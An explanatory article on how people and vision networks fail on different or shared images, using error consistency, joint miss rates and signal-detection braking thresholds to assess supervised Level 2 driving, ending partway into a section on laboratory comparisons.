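# How human and machine object recognition fail differently, and what this means for cars that need a supervising driver

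## Vision in cars that need a supervising driver

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches. They act on the output of neural networks, programs that have learned from examples to recognise vehicles, people and other things on the road using data from cameras and other sensors. In nearly all of these cars, the person in the driver's seat must still watch the road and correct the car when it goes wrong. This supervision is useful only if the driver notices the car's mistakes. A second observer adds little if it fails on the same images as the first, but two equally accurate observers can fail on different images, and then each can catch the other's mistakes.

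A car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and a van is standing in its lane 150 metres ahead. If the car's network had registered the van, the car would start to brake at about this point, because firm braking at 3 m/s² takes 150 metres to stop it. But the network misses the van. A miss occurs when an object that matters is present and the observer, human or machine, does not register it. The car holds its speed. The driver can still stop short of the van by braking at 6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop and takes 75 metres, but must start within two and a half seconds. (For distance d, speed v and braking a, the time left is d/v − v/(2a).) The article *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* puts the delay between a situation becoming visible and the start of a person's response at a fraction of a second at best, and at tens of seconds where the situation calls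 for thought. The driver therefore has enough time to react by reflex but not to think for long.

### From camera to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, and in many cars radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), collect raw data. A perception module turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Its core is a detector, a network that finds and labels each object in a scene. A tracker then links detections of the same object across successive images. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planning module picks a path and a speed, and a control module turns this plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

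Recognition can go wrong at the start of this chain. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which an insect landed on a rear camera and the software rebuilt the surroundings with a giant fly blocking the way. The detector can also fail when the camera works, for instance because its training covered some type of object poorly (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021, *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*). A detector attaches a confidence score to each detection, and changes in weather or light can lead it to give wrong detections high scores or correct ones scores that are too low (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*).

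Later steps make up for many of these errors. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) note in *Failing to Learn* that detectors often lose an object from one image to the next even when little has moved, but a tracker can usually follow the same patch of the picture across the gap. In the driving software that *ADPerf* (2025) examines, the tracker treats an obstacle as gone only after it has been undetected for more than a second. A shorter gap does little harm, but after a longer one the obstacle comes back as a new object with no history, and the forecast of its path is poor. In one case in *ADPerf*, this made the car replan so often that it froze.

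However, a tracker can follow an object only after the detector has found it at least once. Ramanagopal and colleagues give the example of a car pulling out of a driveway. If the detector detects it ten images late, the collision may already have happened.

Planning can also tolerate errors about objects the car was never going to hit. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three detection systems on recordings of real drives and calculated the hardest braking that each missed vehicle would have required at any moment. On one of their two datasets, between 70% and 84% of the missed vehicles would have required less than 2 m/s², which is comfortable braking. The calculation ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that it scored as critical were off the recording car's path. But one system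 also failed for about 16 seconds to report a vehicle almost directly ahead in the same lane. Traffic was slowing to a stop and the required braking peaked at 2.4 m/s², but the same gap would have been more dangerous at motorway speed.

These were recordings, so no car acted on the errors. Nascimento and colleagues used simulation to test how such errors affect driving. They corrupted the information passing from perception to control in 9,661 runs of a simulated car crossing a junction without traffic lights, and compared these with 8,695 clean runs. Deleted objects, blind regions, phantom objects and delays each significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in reported positions narrowed the gaps between vehicles without a significant rise in collisions. The later steps therefore tolerated some distortion, but did not compensate well for objects missing from their input.

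### What laboratories test and what cars run

Most laboratory comparisons of people and machines use a classifier, a network that gives one label to a whole image, rather than a detector or a whole chain. Research on road signs often does the same. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 230 people images of single road signs, some altered, and asked them whether they would recognise each sign and then whether "current AI technology" would.

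A classifier is given an object that has already been framed, so its only possible mistake is to label it wrongly. A detector has to find the object first, so it can also miss a pedestrian, put a box on empty road or put the box in the wrong place. Labelling a van as a truck is an error for a classifier, but it often makes no difference to a car that would stop for either. A correct label in the wrong place can be dangerous. Buerkle and colleagues treat a position error of about one metre as enough to confuse a pedestrian on the road with one beside it.

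Counts of detector misses also depend on how a miss is defined. Kaul and colleagues scored a vehicle as missed when no detection lay within two metres of its true centre. A detection 2.1 metres off therefore counted as a miss, although they acknowledge that a real planner might have coped with it.

Some cars have now moved away from the modular chain. An end-to-end network turns camera images and other sensor data directly into steering and acceleration, with every part trained together for the final driving task. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving software made this change with version 12 in 2024, when one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. End-to-end designs vary considerably. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that such systems keep their internal structure but couple it around the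 driving behaviour.

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA combines both designs, running an end-to-end network for the core driving in parallel with a classical safety stack. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a monitor that hands control to the classical stack when confidence in the network drops. That should help with errors that lower the network's confidence, but it is less obvious how it would help when the network is wrong but its confidence stays high.

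An end-to-end network may not keep a list of objects that an outsider could check against the road. In that case, the evidence of a miss is in how the car drives, such as when it doesn't slow for a van ahead. Laboratory results on classifiers are therefore only indirect evidence about these cars, because they measure how well a system names objects, not how well it finds them or drives in response to them.

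### Who backs up whom

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually used to describe the driver's role, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed on a sustained basis, while the driver supervises constantly and remains responsible for detecting and responding to objects and events. At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over when prompted.

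According to SAE International, the driver must supervise a Level 2 system because it cannot recognise or respond to some events. The levels describe roles rather than performance, so a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. The standard therefore makes the driver responsible for watching the road, but does not establish whether people can do this well.

Level 3 requires far more of the machine, because the driver may be reading instead of watching the road. The car requests help when it is about to leave its permitted conditions or when it detects a fault in itself. If it never detects an object, it may not make a request. This is one reason to expect Level 3 only in easy conditions, and the systems on sale were limited. BMW's version worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).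 It cost an extra 6,000 euros, and heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW decided to drop it from the 7 Series in spring 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. Mercedes had already dropped its Level 3 system.

Both companies turned to "Level 2+", the industry's label for more capable systems that still need supervision. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe Level 2+ systems that drive to a chosen destination, usually without intervention, while the driver stays responsible throughout. They argue that such a car's safety depends on the network and the supervisor together. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) says current consumer cars offer only features that support an attentive driver, and warns that partial automation has "considerable limitations in detecting hazards".

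Automatic emergency braking reverses the arrangement. The person drives, and the system brakes when its software calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. SAE International leaves it outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment. With a real obstacle ahead, there are four possible outcomes under each arrangement:

| Outcome | Level 2: the driver backs up the machine | Driving by hand with automatic emergency braking: the machine backs up the driver |
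|---|---|---|
| Both right | The car slows and the driver has nothing to correct | The driver brakes and the system stays idle |
| Only the machine wrong | The driver must brake or steer in time | The driver brakes as usual |
| Only the driver wrong | The car slows anyway | The system brakes, perhaps late |
| Both wrong (joint miss) | Nobody brakes | Nobody brakes |

A joint miss, in which machine and driver miss the same object at the same time, is the worst outcome under either arrangement. How often it happens depends partly on error consistency, the degree to which two observers are right and wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It also depends on what the machine and driver were doing beforehand. Someone driving by hand has to watch the road to stay on it, but a supervising driver can look away repeatedly while the car slows properly for everything,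 and get no hint that nobody was ready to catch a mistake.

A car can have both partial automation and automatic emergency braking, but the emergency braking may not add much as a third observer alongside the driver and the automation. SAE International notes that a driving automation system can share hardware and software with a car's other systems. If the emergency braking relies on the same camera and detector as the automation, the two will tend to miss the same objects. The emergency braking may also be switched off. In 2026 the NTSB asked Ford to change BlueCruise, its partial automation system, so that it requires automatic emergency braking to be engaged.

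### Why misses stay silent

A false alarm is the opposite of a miss, and occurs when the observer reports an object or hazard that is not there. Whether misses or false alarms are more common depends on the detector and its settings. Ramanagopal and colleagues wrote that misses far outnumbered false alarms among the leading detectors of their day. In the recordings that Kaul and colleagues analysed, one system reported 36,239 cars that were not there and missed 3,252 real ones. They had counted every detection with a confidence score above 0.1, a low threshold that allows many false alarms. Carmakers face a similar choice when they set the braking threshold, which is how strong the evidence of an obstacle must be before the car slows.

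The two errors also differ in what the driver can feel. One of the phantoms in those recordings persisted for 19 seconds, some 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car moving at about 8 m/s. If the car had braked in response throughout, it would have lost 7.2 m/s, nearly all its speed, which any driver would notice. Ramanagopal and colleagues likewise observe that test drivers can easily flag false alarms because the car stops or swerves for no reason.

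False alarms can still cause harm. Buerkle and colleagues treat them as a problem of comfort rather than safety, which is hard to reconcile with the simulations of Nascimento and colleagues, where phantom objects raised the odds of a collision. But the driver can at least notice a false alarm that changes the car's motion.

When a car misses an object, it may not brake, swerve or warn the driver. The driver can then find out only by watching the road or by noticing that the car has failed to act, which becomes apparent late. Until the van is 150 metres away, the car cruises whether or not it has detected it. A driver who is watching the road can brake on seeing the van, whatever the car has detected, but one who waits for the car to respond first loses part of the two and a half seconds finding out that it will not.

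Engineers can find some missed objects afterwards by looking for inconsistencies. Ramanagopal and colleagues searched for places where a tracker predicted an object but the detector found none, or where the detector found an object in the image from only one of two side-by-side cameras. If the detector missed an object in every image, there is no inconsistency and neither method can find it.

Everyday driving gives people a poor sense of how the car's vision fails. Most misses have no consequences because they involve objects that require little or no braking, while many false alarms cause braking that the driver can feel. After thousands of kilometres, a driver could reasonably conclude that the car's main fault is excessive caution. That driver may also see the van clearly and assume that the car has detected it too. The case for a supervising driver therefore depends not only on whether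 people see what the machine misses, but also on whether they act in time.

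## Theory: shared errors, braking thresholds and costs

Suppose a detector and a driver face the same 100 obstacles and each misses five. Both are 95% accurate whether they miss the same five or five different ones, so accuracy does not measure how much their errors overlap.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure that can. They gave people and networks the same images and recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Some agreement comes from chance. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, still agree on 90.5% of images (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Error consistency, or kappa, corrects for this expected agreement:

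kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two observers are right and wrong on the same images, 0 when their errors overlap as often as chance would produce, and negative when they overlap less than that. In the opening example, kappa is 1 if the detector and the driver miss the same five obstacles. If they have no misses in common, the observed agreement is 90% and kappa is about −0.05. When both observers are accurate, kappa is only slightly below 0 even if their errors never overlap.

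*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. It is the fraction of images on which one observer copies the other's result, if the two are equally accurate and otherwise answer independently. At a kappa of 0.4, a driver who misses 5% of obstacles would also miss 43% of those that an equally accurate machine misses. Copying accounts for 40 percentage points, and chance adds 3, which is 5% of the remaining 60.

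### From kappa to joint misses

For a supervising driver, the important number is the joint miss rate, the share of obstacles that both observers miss. It follows from kappa and the two miss rates. Let pm be the machine's miss rate, ph the human's and a the joint miss rate. The machine alone misses pm − a of the obstacles and the human alone misses ph − a. They therefore disagree on pm + ph − 2a, and the observed agreement is 1 − pm − ph + 2a. If their errors were independent, the joint miss rate would be pm·ph and the expected agreement would be 1 − pm − ph + 2·pm·ph. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

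kappa = 2·(a − pm·ph) / (pm + ph − 2·pm·ph)

and solving for a gives

a = pm·ph + kappa·(pm + ph − 2·pm·ph)/2

The first term is the overlap that chance produces, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses.

As an illustration, suppose that a machine misses 2% of obstacles and an attentive driver misses 5%. At a kappa of 0, the joint miss rate is 0.1%. At a kappa of 0.4, the second term adds 1.36 points, which brings the joint miss rate to 1.46%. The value of 0.4 is deliberately pessimistic, since *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) never found a higher one between people and networks.

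In this example, the driver sees 95% of what the machine misses when kappa is 0, but only 27% when it is 0.4. That drop is much larger than one might expect from a kappa of 0.4, and larger than in the copying example, where the two observers were equally accurate. Here the machine makes fewer errors than the driver, so at the same kappa the driver also misses a larger share of what the machine misses.

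### The driver also has to be watching

Let q be the chance that the driver is looking at the road and has time to react. A watching driver could see pm − a of the obstacles that the machine misses, and catches a fraction q of them. The rest go uncaught:

uncaught misses = pm − q·(pm − a)

With the same miss rates as before, the results are:

| Chance q that the driver is watching and has time | Uncaught misses at kappa 0 | Uncaught misses at kappa 0.4 |
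|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 1.46% |
| 90% | 0.29% | 1.51% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 1.73% |
| 10% | 1.81% | 1.95% |
| 0% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

Different errors help only if the driver is attentive. If the driver is always ready, independent errors (a kappa of 0) reduce uncaught misses to less than a tenth of their level at a kappa of 0.4. The reduction is about 40% if the driver is ready half the time, and almost disappears if the driver is ready 10% of the time. Attention also helps little when the errors are shared. Raising the driver's readiness q from 50% to 100% removes only 0.27 percentage points of uncaught misses at a kappa of 0.4, compared with 0.95 points at a kappa of 0.

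The calculation simplifies by treating q as the same for every obstacle the driver could see. Drivers may watch more closely in fog, when the machine is also more likely to fail, which would make supervision more useful than the table indicates. Supervision could be less useful on an easy motorway, where a driver relaxes and then meets a stationary van. Some obstacles also become visible too late for even a watching driver to brake. The value of ph has to come from attentive people, because q already accounts for inattention.

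### Why laboratory values do not transfer to the road

Putting a kappa from a laboratory into the formula does not give the joint miss rate of a real car, for several reasons.

The accuracies of the machine and the driver set the bounds on kappa. Geirhos and colleagues show that observed agreement cannot exceed 1 minus the difference between the accuracies. If the machine is right 98% of the time and the driver 95%, observed agreement is at most 97% and expected agreement is 93.2%. Kappa can then range from −0.03 to 0.56. At 0.56, the driver misses everything the machine misses, which is the worst possible case for supervision, even though kappa is well below 1.

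If the driver's miss rate rises to 10%, the upper bound on kappa falls to 0.31. A kappa of 0.4 would then give a joint miss rate of 2.5%, which is impossible because the machine misses only 2% of obstacles in total. Klein, Meven and colleagues prove that if one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 however often the other is wrong. A low kappa can therefore mean that two observers fail on different images, or that one fails much more often than the other.

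Kappa is also unstable when errors are rare. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann give an example with about 100 images, where two observers share one mistake and each make one more on different images. Their kappa is 0.49, but one additional image that both get wrong raises it to 0.66. If they had been wrong on about half the images, the same addition would have changed kappa by less than 0.001. Klein, Meven and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images and accuracies of around 75%, no higher than 90%. In their simulations with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide. The machine and driver above would fall outside the recommended range, because the machine would miss only about 20 of 1,000 obstacles.

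Researchers get around this by making the images harder. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann added noise or blur, and they acknowledge it is unclear how far the differences they found would carry over to clean images or other corruptions. The viewing conditions also differ from driving. In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, whereas a driver may watch a van grow larger for several seconds.

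Finally, kappa depends on the mix of conditions. Suppose that one obstacle in twenty appears in fog. The machine misses 30% of the obstacles in fog and about 0.5% of the rest, while the driver misses 40% and about 3%. Their overall miss rates are still about 2% and 5%. If their errors are independent within each condition, their joint miss rate over all obstacles is about 0.6%, six times what it would be if their errors were independent overall, and kappa is about 0.15. A laboratory that tested only clear images, or only foggy ones, would have found a kappa of 0. The formula still shows how much depends on overlap, but the relevant overlap is the one on the roads where people use the car.

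### Setting the braking threshold

The calculation so far assumes a fixed miss rate for the machine, but carmakers partly choose that rate when they set the braking threshold. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to human perception, describes this choice.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with medical tests. Each test gives a value on a scale, such as the pressure inside an eye. Diseased eyes tend to have higher pressure than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold detects more disease but also causes more false alarms. In the paper's illustration of breast cancer screening, a stricter threshold detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a more lenient one detects 95%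 and wrongly flags 50%. The only way to improve both figures at once is to get better evidence, which in a car could mean a better camera, an additional radar or a better network.

To find the best threshold, it helps to express evidence as a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the sensor readings would be with an obstacle present than without one. Let P be how often an obstacle is present. Before the car looks, the odds of an obstacle are P/(1 − P), and the evidence multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio. Braking is worthwhile when the probability of an obstacle times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability of no obstacle times the cost of a false alarm. The car should therefore brake when the likelihood ratio is above

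[(1 − P)/P] · [cost of false alarm / cost of miss]

Suppose an obstacle is present on 1 in 10,000 occasions and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 9,999/1,000, or about 10, because the rarity of obstacles raises it by a factor of about 10,000 and the severity of a miss lowers it by a factor of 1,000.

A likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability of an obstacle only from 0.01% to 0.1%. A car that follows this rule will brake when it is 99.9% likely that nothing is there, because hitting an obstacle does so much harm. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) compares the same two expected costs for collision warnings, and gives the example of a miss 10 times as costly as a false alarm. At that ratio, a system should warn only once the chance of a collision passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. The two cost ratios lead to very different thresholds,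 and signal detection theory can't determine which is right, because that depends on how much harm each error does.

### Rare obstacles and unwanted braking

Because obstacles are rare, most braking will be for false alarms, even with a very good detector. If a detector has a 99% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and there are obstacles on 100 of a million occasions, the car brakes for 99 of them. It also brakes on about 1,000 of the 999,900 occasions when nothing is there. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 brakings, or 9%, are for real obstacles.

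Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that collisions are so rare that even sensitive systems with low false-alarm rates would produce mostly false warnings. They added that experience with other technologies shows drivers dislike such warnings. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an earlier result by Sorkin and Woods, who showed that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. This favours a higher threshold than the simple cost formula gives, because a false alarm can also make people respond less to later alarms.

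Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022, *Safe Perception*) designed a monitor that uses lidar to find objects the main perception system has missed. They report a miss rate below 0.2% and a false-positive rate below 2%, and warn that frequent false alarms would cause undesired braking. If a car braked directly on a signal with a 2% false-alarm rate, and obstacles were present on 1 in 10,000 occasions, only about 1 in 200 brakings would be for a real obstacle. This example shows why a car needs further checks between detecting something and braking for it, but it doesn't predict how their system would perform, because their figures describe detection rather than braking.

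The result also depends on what counts as an occasion. If each camera image counted as one, a car taking ten images a second would go through 10,000 occasions in about 17 minutes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would brake unnecessarily ten times in that period, which is more than buyers would accept. Real systems combine evidence over time. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), some conditions trigger braking at once, but otherwise the car brakes only if an object's risk score stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive detections.

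Errors in successive images are often related, so requiring three detections in a row prevents fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, it would cut a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to one in a billion, while lowering the hit rate only from 99% to 97%. But the phantom car that lasted 19 seconds in the recordings of Kaul and colleagues would have passed this test. Waiting also takes time, and the driver in the motorway example had only two and a half seconds to start braking.

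### Counting on the driver

A supervising driver raises the best threshold because a miss that the driver catches does little harm. If drivers catch 90% of the machine's misses, the average cost of a miss falls from 1,000 times the cost of a false alarm to 100 times, and the best threshold rises from about 10 to about 100. A designer who trusts the driver can therefore justify a car that brakes less readily, with fewer unwanted brakings but more missed obstacles. If drivers actually catch only half the misses, the threshold should be about 20.

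How much this matters depends on the detector. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for where the best threshold falls on the evidence scale. The calculation below applies it to a detector as good as the one above, and assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for when there is an obstacle and one for when there isn't.

| Share of misses that drivers catch | Best threshold | Machine misses per 100 obstacles | Unwanted brakings per million occasions |
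|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.1 | 860 |
| Half | 20 | 1.6 | 550 |
| 90% | 100 | 3.2 | 190 |

A designer who sets the threshold at 100 expects 0.3 uncaught misses per 100 obstacles. If drivers catch only half of the misses, the true figure is 1.6, five times as many as planned and twice as many as with a threshold of 20. The total cost of misses and false alarms is then about a third higher than it needs to be. The mistake would be hard to notice while driving, because the higher threshold also removes most of the unwanted braking, so the car feels better to drive even though it depends more on its driver.

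A 90% catch rate is hard to reach. By the earlier formula, the driver catches a share q·(1 − a/pm) of the machine's misses. If errors are independent and the driver misses 5% of obstacles, this share reaches 90% only if the driver is ready about 95% of the time. With the same miss rates and a kappa of 0.4, it cannot exceed 27% even if the driver never looks away, and the threshold should then be no higher than about 14. Assuming a high catch rate therefore means assuming both that drivers are attentive and that they see the obstacles the machine misses.

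Changing the braking threshold may also change how much the car's misses overlap with the driver's. A lower threshold lets the car brake on weaker evidence, so the objects it still misses may be ones that anyone would find hard to see. If so, drivers would catch a smaller share of them. The total number of misses would still fall, so this need not be a reason to keep the threshold high. But a catch rate measured on one version of the software may not hold for the next.

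Automatic emergency braking is different because it is needed when the driver has probably already failed to react, and such a driver will catch far fewer of its misses than an alert driver would. A designer who assumed the catch rate of attentive drivers would therefore rely too much on the driver.

### Costs and behaviour are not fixed

The figure of 1,000 to 1 covers many different situations. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) defines total risk as the sum of each hazardous event's probability times its severity. Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than hitting an empty cardboard box. If the only possible obstacle were an equally rare box, and hitting it did no more harm than braking for nothing, the threshold would be about 10,000 instead of 10. But the car has to recognise the object before it can apply the right cost, and recognition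 may have failed.

The harm from a false alarm varies too. Hard braking on an empty road startles the people in the car, while the same braking in front of a lorry could cause a crash. If following traffic made a false alarm ten times as harmful, the best threshold would rise from 10 to 100. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes how this concern led carmakers to tune the automatic emergency braking systems of the time for extremely few false alarms and accept more misses. They also limited the systems to low speeds, because false alarms are more dangerous at high speed. A miss is usually worse at high speed as well, so speed's effect on the threshold depends on which harm grows faster.

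*Vision Zero* proposes braking earlier and more gently, so that a false alarm does not jolt the driver or surprise the driver behind. This makes each false alarm less harmful, which allows a lower braking threshold and fewer misses. The trade-off is better than with changing the threshold alone, but the car has to detect the obstacle early enough for gentle braking to work.

The simple formula also leaves out the value of correct decisions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to people who check AI output, uses a fuller version that includes it. For a car, this means weighting a miss by how much worse it is than braking for the same obstacle. If braking would come too late to prevent much harm, that difference is small, and the best threshold is higher.

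Two false alarms with the same physical effect can affect the driver differently. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish alarms that seem random from alarms for situations that the system classifies as dangerous but the driver does not. A driver can understand why a car brakes for a cyclist who turns out to be no threat, but if it brakes for nothing visible, the driver learns only that the car is unreliable.

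The least secure assumption is that drivers behave the same way whatever the car does. Drivers also have a threshold for detecting hazards, and that threshold changes. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) reanalysed five online experiments in which licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Even among the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous, participants missed at least twice as many when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. The effect was smaller when participants received no feedback on their answers.

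When hazards were rare, people also needed a clip to look more dangerous before they called it a hazard. The threshold formula changes in the same direction: if costs stay the same, the best threshold when hazards appear in 4% of clips is 24 times as high as at 50%. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain the higher miss rate, and telling drivers to try harder may not remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn. A supervising driver watches for events far rarer than 1 in 25, but has seconds rather than a third of a second to see them, and much more to lose from a miss.

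In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), drivers in a simulator were more vigilant when the braking system was less sensitive. Changing the braking threshold may therefore change the catch rate, so a designer cannot set the threshold from a single measurement of that rate.

One response is to measure the driver's attention during the drive instead of assuming an average. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, describes a collision-warning system that can delay its warning when the driver is attending to the vehicle ahead. Braking could be adjusted in the same way. With the costs used above, the threshold might be 100 while the driver is watching the road and catching 90% of misses, and 10 when the driver looks away. This would work only if the car could judge attention reliably, but a driver whose eyes are on the road may still be thinking about something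 else.

A better machine may help less than its miss rate suggests. Suppose that a software update cuts the machine's miss rate from 2% to 1%, while the driver's miss rate stays at 5% and the errors are independent. If the driver is ready half the time both before and after the update, uncaught misses also fall by half, from 1.05% to about 0.53%. But if the driver pays less attention because the car makes fewer mistakes, and is now ready only 20% of the time, uncaught misses fall only to 0.81%.

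## Laboratory comparisons: do people and networks fail on the same images?

The calculations in the theory section used values of kappa from 0 to 0.4. The actual values for people and networks have to come from experiments, nearly all of which use still pictures of single objects.

### How the experiments work

In the standard design, people and networks sort the same pictures into the same categories. The pictures come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers merge many of its 1,000 narrow labels into 16 everyday categories, such as car, bird and bottle, and then degrade the pictures, for example with noise, blur or reduced contrast. Each person sees a picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise called a mask, which limits further processing in the brain. The person then picks a category. A network gives a probability for each narrow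 label, and the researchers average these probabilities within each category and take the category with the highest average as the network's answer. They then mark every response right or wrong, so that they can calculate kappa for any two observers.

The degraded pictures produce the errors the method needs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that agreement between two observers on a picture is weak evidence about how either one works.

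Geirhos and others began by comparing accuracy in 2017, and people were far ahead. Noise and blur that barely affected a person's accuracy could ruin a network's. Networks then improved until their accuracy on ordinary photographs was similar to people's, so in 2020 the group introduced error consistency to find differences that accuracy doesn't measure. Their larger 2021 study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered picture, usually with four to six people for each kind. Newer networks trained on much more data had come closer to people, and the closest was a version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures. But agreement was still higher among people than between people and networks.

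That gap was about 0.2 in kappa, and it remained when Klein, Meven and colleagues recalculated the results with confidence intervals. The ranking of individual networks was much less certain, because each network's interval overlapped a neighbour's. The researchers also noticed that the comparison favours people. Two people usually have similar accuracy, while a person and a network often do not. Unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can be, which may explain part of the gap.

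### Do people err like networks at a glance?

Klein, Brendel and Wichmann tested one explanation for why people and networks fail on different pictures. Networks trained to recognise objects are also good at predicting the activity of cells in the primate visual system, which is odd if the two systems work so differently. Both findings could hold if a network resembles only the brain's first rapid pass over an image, when signals mostly travel in one direction. Feedback and memory would then make people's errors less like the network's. If so, people who have time only for the first pass should err more like networks. As viewing time increased, kappa between people and networks would start near 0, when nobody can see the picture, then rise to a peak and fall again.

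To test this, they showed pictures for six lengths of time, from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds, each followed by a mask. They cut the categories to eight (airplane, boat, car, bike, elephant, bear, dog and bird) so that people could answer quickly by tapping a symbol on a touchscreen. People had 800 milliseconds to answer, though the researchers repeated the two longest viewing times with a limit of 1,500. Each observer completed 5,760 trials over two visits of about two hours. The sample was small, with eight observers according to one part of the paper and nine according to another.

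The median response came 694 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Tapping a highlighted symbol, with nothing to recognise, took 367 milliseconds, and signals need about another 100 milliseconds to reach the part of the brain that responds selectively to objects. The researchers conclude that feedback had at most about 200 milliseconds to influence an answer.

The ten networks included four older designs, two versions of CLIP and several other modern networks trained on large datasets. One of the ten, BagNet, can use small patches of a picture but not its overall layout. The researchers expected it to be the least human-like and included it as a check on the method.

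People who saw a picture for 17 milliseconds were right 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. At 267 milliseconds they were right on 94.7% of clear pictures, 90.8% of noisy ones and 87.0% of blurred ones. The newest group of networks scored 86.6% on noisy pictures and 82.6% on blurred ones, close enough to people's scores for kappa to be informative.

The predicted peak did not appear. Kappa between people and networks was about 0 at 8.3 milliseconds, when people were guessing. It rose with viewing time but never exceeded 0.4. Agreement between people also rose, then levelled off near the values from earlier studies, which average about 0.4 on clear pictures. From 17 milliseconds onwards, people agreed more with one another than with the networks. How a network was built or trained made no consistent difference, except that very inaccurate networks were also less like people.

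This suggests that the differences arise early in human vision, not from later deliberation. Even during a brief look at the road, then, a supervising driver processes the scene differently from the car. This doesn't mean that a brief look is enough, because these observers didn't have to search for the object and knew that every picture contained one of eight things.

Agreement between networks depended heavily on where the pictures came from. Kappa between pairs of networks averaged 0.19 on clear pictures from ImageNet's training set and 0.33 on pictures that ImageNet holds back for testing. For one pair, the values were 0 and 0.67. Once the researchers added noise or blur to the pictures, their source hardly mattered. A carmaker who measured kappa on footage used to train the network could therefore get a badly misleading value.

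The researchers also checked how much bad labels had affected earlier results. In the older data, 788 of 3,259 clear pictures had been misclassified by at least one person, and at least 74 of those had an ambiguous or otherwise faulty label. Removing such pictures lowered kappa between people from 0.43 to 0.40, a change well within the statistical noise. However, careful selection, with clean labels and only eight easy categories, made errors on clear pictures too rare for a reliable kappa, so the conclusions rest on the noisy and blurred ones.

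### Mild and severe degradation

It is hard to say whether a certain amount of blur is worse than a certain loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put different degradations on one scale by measuring how much each of them hurts human accuracy. They convert an accuracy a into its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%, and then calculate

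score = (mean logit on degraded pictures − mean logit on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures

On clear pictures, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A degradation that lowered accuracy to 75% would score about −3.7.

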